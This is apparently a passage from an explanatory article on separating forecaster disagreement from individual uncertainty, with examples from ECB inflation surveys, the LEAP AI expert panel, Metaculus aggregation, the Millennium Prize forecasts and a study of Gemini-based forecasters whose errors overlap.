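None of these samples includes the inflation of 2021 to 2023. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) extended a regression from the 2016 paper by Abel and colleagues to the second quarter of 2026. The regression tests whether average uncertainty about inflation rises with the average inflation forecast, and does not include dispersion. The 2016 paper had found no relationship. On the longer sample, the slope was 0.30, with a standard error of 0.06, and expected inflation explained half of the variation in uncertainty.

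Vansteenberghe attributes the earlier null result to a lack of high inflation forecasts. Uncertainty is roughly flat when expected inflation is below the ECB's 2 percent target and rises when it is above. Up to 2013, the average forecast was above 2 percent in only 6 of 60 surveys, and never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

A second regression added dispersion, measured as the standard deviation of the point forecasts. Standard errors are in brackets.

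| Sample | Slope on dispersion | Slope on average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2013 | 0.49 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.07) |
| 1999–mid-2026 | 0.56 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.05) |

The years of high inflation overturned the null result for expected inflation, but the link with dispersion was already in the original sample at nearly the same strength. The extra years mainly made that estimate more precise. This fits the correlation of 0.46 that Rich and colleagues had found for the same variable and horizon. On the longer sample, adding dispersion raised the explained share of the variation from 51 to 70 percent. The claim that dispersion is uninformative about inflation uncertainty in the euro area is therefore too strong. The critics' results for growth, unemployment and longer horizons stand, because Vansteenberghe did not re-test them.

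Even for inflation, the size of the link is doubtful. During the surge, many forecasters put a lot of probability in the open-ended top bin, so their measured uncertainty depends on the upper limit chosen for that bin. Vansteenberghe set it at the highest inflation rate on record, 10.6 percent. With the narrower bin that Abel and colleagues used, the slope on expected inflation fell from 0.30 to 0.10, though it remained statistically significant. Vansteenberghe reports this check only for the regression without dispersion, so the slope of 0.56 on dispersion in the other regression could be just as sensitive. That regression also assumes that uncertainty rises linearly with expected inflation, although it seems to rise only above 2 percent. If forecasters also disagreed more when inflation was high, the slope on dispersion may include part of that effect.

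### Where the two sides part

Some of the dispute is about levels and changes. By Lahiri and Sheng's model, dispersion should be most useful in calm times, but Boero and colleagues found it informative in turbulent ones. Both can be right, because the correlation between dispersion and uncertainty depends on how much uncertainty varies over the period. Suppose measured disagreement follows uncertainty one for one, apart from random noise with a variance of 1. In a calm decade, when uncertainty has a variance of 0.25 over time, the correlation is √(0.25/1.25), or 0.45. In a turbulent decade, with a variance of 4, it is √(4/5), or 0.89. The relationship is the same in both decades, but an economist would call dispersion a good proxy only in the turbulent one.

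Noise is only part of the explanation, however. Rich and Tracy compared 1999–2007 with the more uncertain years 2010–2017 and found in both periods only a weak link between a forecaster's distance from the others and that forecaster's uncertainty. Their result is most relevant to someone deciding how to treat an outlier, because it suggests that an outlier is not necessarily less confident than the rest. Someone comparing one year with another should give more weight to the averages.

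The harder disagreement is over whether the histograms are good enough to be the standard. All the critics' tests treat them as the measure of what forecasters believe, and they have several faults:

- **Rounding.** Boero and colleagues examined almost 18,000 probabilities from the Bank of England survey and found that nearly two thirds were multiples of five.
- **Too few bins.** Boero and colleagues showed that when several earlier studies fitted normal curves to two-bin histograms, the variance they obtained depended on when the software stopped searching.
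- **Open-ended bins.** In late 2022 the average inflation forecast in the ECB survey was 5.01 percent, which was inside the top bin. In a companion paper, *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, Vansteenberghe advises treating the level of measured uncertainty in 2022 and 2023 as an order of magnitude.
- **Changes to the form.** The US survey halved the width of its bins in 2014, which caused a break in measured uncertainty that a careless reader could attribute to monetary policy.

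The lasting differences in the uncertainty respondents report may also be partly due to flaws in the histograms. Boero and colleagues ranked 17 regular respondents by uncertainty and got almost the same order for both variables and all three horizons. One respondent reported the highest uncertainty, at a constant level, for ten surveys in a row, missed the next, and then returned with lower figures and a different pattern of rounding. Boero and colleagues suspected a change of staff, model or method. If the width of a histogram depends partly on an institution's habits, it will respond too little to events, and this will explain some of the weak correlation with dispersion.

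Rich and colleagues found that average uncertainty in the histograms also had essentially no relationship to the size of later forecast errors, for either inflation or growth. Errors varied about seven times as much as stated uncertainty for inflation and over ten times as much for growth, so a short sample could easily miss a real link. Still, the critics have not shown that histograms are a better guide than dispersion to the actual risk of forecast error.

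Rich and Tracy accept that a histogram gives only an estimated proxy for a forecaster's uncertainty, which nobody can observe. The low correlations are therefore between two imperfect measures, as in Bomberger and Frazer's 1981 comparison of dispersion with past errors. Histograms are a better benchmark than past errors because forecasters state their own uncertainty in them, but a weak correlation with them does not prove that dispersion is uninformative.

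## Reading AI expert surveys and Metaculus distributions

Forecasts about AI often come with a band around the central number. Bands with the same percentile labels may show how far apart the experts' central forecasts are, how wide a range a typical expert gives, or the spread of the pooled distribution, which combines the two.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, publishes all three. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which drew answers from 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. On many numerical questions, each expert gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The table shows results for three of these questions, in percent.

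| Question | Median forecast | Middle half of experts' medians | Typical expert's 25th–75th percentile | Pooled 25th–75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18 | 9–30 | 9–28 | 7–35 |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20 | 10–40 | 8–35 | 7–46 |
| Sales of new US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25 | 10–50 | 10–43 | 8–54 |

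The first band measures disagreement. A quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 9 percent of work hours or less, and a quarter gave 30 percent or more. The second band measures individual uncertainty, and runs from the median of the experts' 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues warn that neither band is a confidence interval. The pooled band is wider than either but much narrower than their sum, because the two sources of spread combine by adding variances rather than widths. For work hours, the first two widths are 21 and 19 points, and √(21² + 19²) is about 28, close to the actual pooled width of 27.

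A typical expert's range can also depend on a condition missing from the headline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 2039 and 2065. These dates assume that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. An expert with exactly these answers would put the chance of such AI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The dates also don't measure how much the experts disagree.

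### How LEAP splits the variation

Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the total variation to each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51 percent to disagreement between forecasters. They first fit a smooth curve to each expert's three percentiles, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one of these. They then average the curves into a pooled distribution, weighting the experts to make the panel more representative, and split its variance using the identity from the first section.

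The split between within-forecaster variance and disagreement depends on parts of the curves that the experts were not asked about. Half of each expert's probability lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, and the variance is very sensitive to how far out it lies. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be less reliable in the tails. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution, and with the same quartiles it has 1.9 times the variance. If every expert's variance were 1.9 times as large and disagreement stayed the same, the within-forecaster share would rise from 49 to about 65 percent, so the result can't be more precise than "roughly half."

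The within-forecaster share also changes with the horizon, which the average doesn't show. For work hours, the pooled standard deviation rises from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the within-forecaster share falls from 65 to 53 percent. In standard deviations, disagreement grows from about 3.4 to 15 points and individual uncertainty from about 4.6 to 16. Disagreement grows faster, as it did in the 1987 study, so dispersion alone would again exaggerate how much less sure the experts are about the later date.

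Members of the public also answer LEAP's questions, and only 37 percent of the variation in their forecasts is within forecasters. A wide spread of public forecasts is therefore a worse sign of individual uncertainty than a wide spread of expert forecasts. This doesn't mean the public is overconfident, which can only be tested by comparing their forecasts with outcomes.

### Economic forecasts with less disagreement

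The half-and-half split does not hold for all AI forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and the public. Across all the experts, differences between forecasters account for about 16 percent of the variance for US economic growth in 2030 and about 52 percent for labour force participation in 2050. Both the variable and the horizon differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which explains the gap.

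Disagreement can make up a small share of total variance even when forecasters differ sharply. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 6 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent. Their mean forecasts are 3.6 and 2.4 percent, so the variance between them is 0.36. Each is also unsure which scenario will occur, so their individual forecasts have variances of 3.84 and 1.44, which average 2.64. Disagreement is therefore only 12 percent of the total variance, although one economist thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does.

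Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts under separate scenarios as well as overall. They concluded that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The spread of overall forecasts alone could not have distinguished these two explanations.

The same paper also shows that closely clustered medians can hide a wide spread. Economists' median forecast for labour force participation in 2030 is 61 percent, and the other groups' medians are close to it. But the economists' pooled distribution runs from 56.9 percent at the 10th percentile to 65.2 at the 90th. For 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, it runs from 44.8 to 64.7. One of the paper's charts shades the area between the median 10th and median 90th percentile forecasts, while another marks the 10th and 90th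 percentiles of the pooled distribution, so readers have to check which range each chart shows.

### Wording and averaging

Some apparent disagreement comes from how a question is worded. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some AI researchers about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about machines that can do so for every occupation. These milestones sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap is unlikely to reflect differences between the two groups of respondents.

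The question format also affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening, while others gave probabilities for fixed years. The fixed-year format led to later forecasts. An analyst who put all these answers on one chart would see a wide spread, partly caused by the difference in format.

How the answers are combined can also change the width of the resulting distribution. Suppose three experts are each certain of the decade in which a milestone will arrive: the 2030s for one, the 2050s for another and the 2090s for the third. Averaging their probabilities gives each of those decades a one-third chance. Taking the median probability of arrival by each year instead gives zero until the 2050s and 100 percent by the end of that decade, so the combined forecast no longer shows the disagreement.

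Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities. In a 2024 reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski used medians, combined the two milestones, and showed the spread of opinion separately. The median forecast was a 20 percent chance by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Adamczewski considered averaging a reasonable alternative, but a median curve should be shown with the spread of expert opinion.

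One LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues reported the experts' average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of that scenario. But someone who expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that most will choose something else. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its description of the result. If some respondents also read the question as asking for the probability of each scenario, the spread of answers mixes two different quantities.

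### What Metaculus displays

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make and update forecasts. Its FAQ has described a "community prediction" that uses each person's latest forecast and gives newer ones more weight. Counting from the oldest, the nth forecast has a weight proportional to e^√n. With 17 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 15 percent of the total weight and the oldest less than 1 percent. A change in the spread of the community prediction can therefore reflect who has updated recently.

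For numerical and date questions, Metaculus takes the weighted average of forecasters' distributions and displays the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the result. For yes/no questions, it takes the weighted median of forecasters' probabilities and displays the range covering the middle half of them. The yes/no range therefore measures how much forecasters disagree about the probability, not how uncertain the outcome is.

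In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters predict the date when an AI working alone will settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. With 17 forecasters, the median was December 2035, and the displayed range ran from before 2030 to August 2045. Under the community's distribution, the date had only about an even chance of falling inside that range.

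The pooled distribution had 26.5 percent of its probability before 2030. That figure could arise because a few recent forecasters were almost certain of an early solution and the rest thought it very unlikely, or because everyone gave it about a one-in-four chance. A reader would need the individual forecasts to separate disagreement from individual uncertainty.

### The Millennium Prize question

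In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a related question about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports these expert probabilities, in percent.

| By the end of | 25th percentile of experts | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| 2030 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 65 |
| 2040 | 30 | 60 | 81 | 95 |

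Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, on November 20. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof came 14 months after the survey closed and 13 months before the first of the survey's three dates.

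That alone does not make the answer "yes" for 2027, because the question requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If humans found it with AI, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that humans probably could not have made it without AI.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, took the first requirement to include the prize rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he notes that these rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. He gave a 2 percent chance for 2027, mainly because of the wait, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. On this reading, a proof released in November 2026 cannot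 count before late 2028. It could also miss the 2030 deadline, since the only previous prize came more than seven years after the solution appeared.

Many of the experts with low forecasts gave the same reason. LEAP also found that experts with high forecasts tended to interpret "substantially assist" broadly, and those with low forecasts narrowly. Part of the spread for 2027 and 2030 therefore reflected disagreement about administrative delay and the meaning of that phrase rather than about AI's mathematical ability. The Metaculus question requires the AI to be "operating independently". Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach, so the AI probably did not meet that condition.

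If LEAP's question resolves as "yes" by 2030, the median expert's probability will have been 80 points too low, twice the width of the range containing the middle half of the panel's forecasts. The experts would share much of that error, and no spread of forecasts could have revealed it in advance. But the outcome would not show that the experts were badly calibrated, because events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. It would also be uninformative that everyone had missed on the same side, because any forecast below 100 percent is too low when a question resolves as "yes".

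A single outcome can still change the relative credibility of two forecasters. If the event happened by 2030, that would favour someone who had said 50 percent over someone who had said 10 percent by a factor of five. This is useful evidence, but their records on other questions could easily outweigh it.

Numerical questions provide better evidence of shared error, because forecasts can be too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY). Forecasters may have been underestimating progress again in spring 2026. LEAP asked them how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for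 experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. An Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The groups agreed closely, but this was no sign that they were right. The results are not independent tests, though, because faster general progress in AI would raise them all together.

### AI forecasters that share a model

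Shared error is a particular concern when the forecasters are themselves AI systems built on the same model. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of how the prices of 232 assets, mostly shares, would change over about three months. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini models produced them, under instructions that represented seven approaches to investing, such as looking for accounting problems or following economic cycles. Ramdowar averaged the seven approaches and measured disagreement by their standard deviation. (Ramdowar founded the company that develops the forecasting platform, but the results are not flattering to it.)

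The average forecast missed by 15.15 percentage points, slightly more than the 14.99-point average error from predicting no price change. The table divides the forecasts into four equal groups by disagreement and shows the average errors in percentage points.

| Disagreement | Error of the AI average | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
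| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

Dispersion worked fairly well as a proxy for uncertainty here, since errors were twice as large in the group with the most disagreement as in the group with the least. But the errors from predicting no change rose just as much. Disagreement identified assets with unpredictable prices, but it didn't clearly show when the AI forecasts were better than predicting no change. The two sets of errors rose similarly partly because the AI forecasts were usually close to zero, with half predicting a change of less than 3.2 points.

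Past price volatility, which anyone can look up, was mostly a better guide to forecast error than disagreement was. The quarter of forecasts for the least volatile assets had an average error of 7.97 points, compared with 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement. After controlling for volatility and a few other factors, Ramdowar found no clear link between disagreement and error. However, nearly all of volatility's advantage over disagreement came from one of the four forecasting rounds.

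Agreement about direction was no more reliable as a signal. When at least six of the seven approaches agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the average forecast got the direction right 53 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when fewer agreed. But when Ramdowar scored the most common direction instead of the average, accuracy was 53 percent with high agreement and 54 percent without it.

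The seven approaches mostly shared the same errors. Individually, they were off by an average of 15.68 points, and combining them reduced that error by only about 3 percent. If their errors had been independent and similar in size, averaging the seven forecasts would have reduced the error by about 62 percent, to roughly 6 points.

The common model may partly explain the large shared errors, but share prices also respond to news that no forecaster has yet seen, which would produce such errors even among unrelated models or human analysts. Ramdowar had no panel of models from different companies for comparison, so the study cannot separate the two causes.
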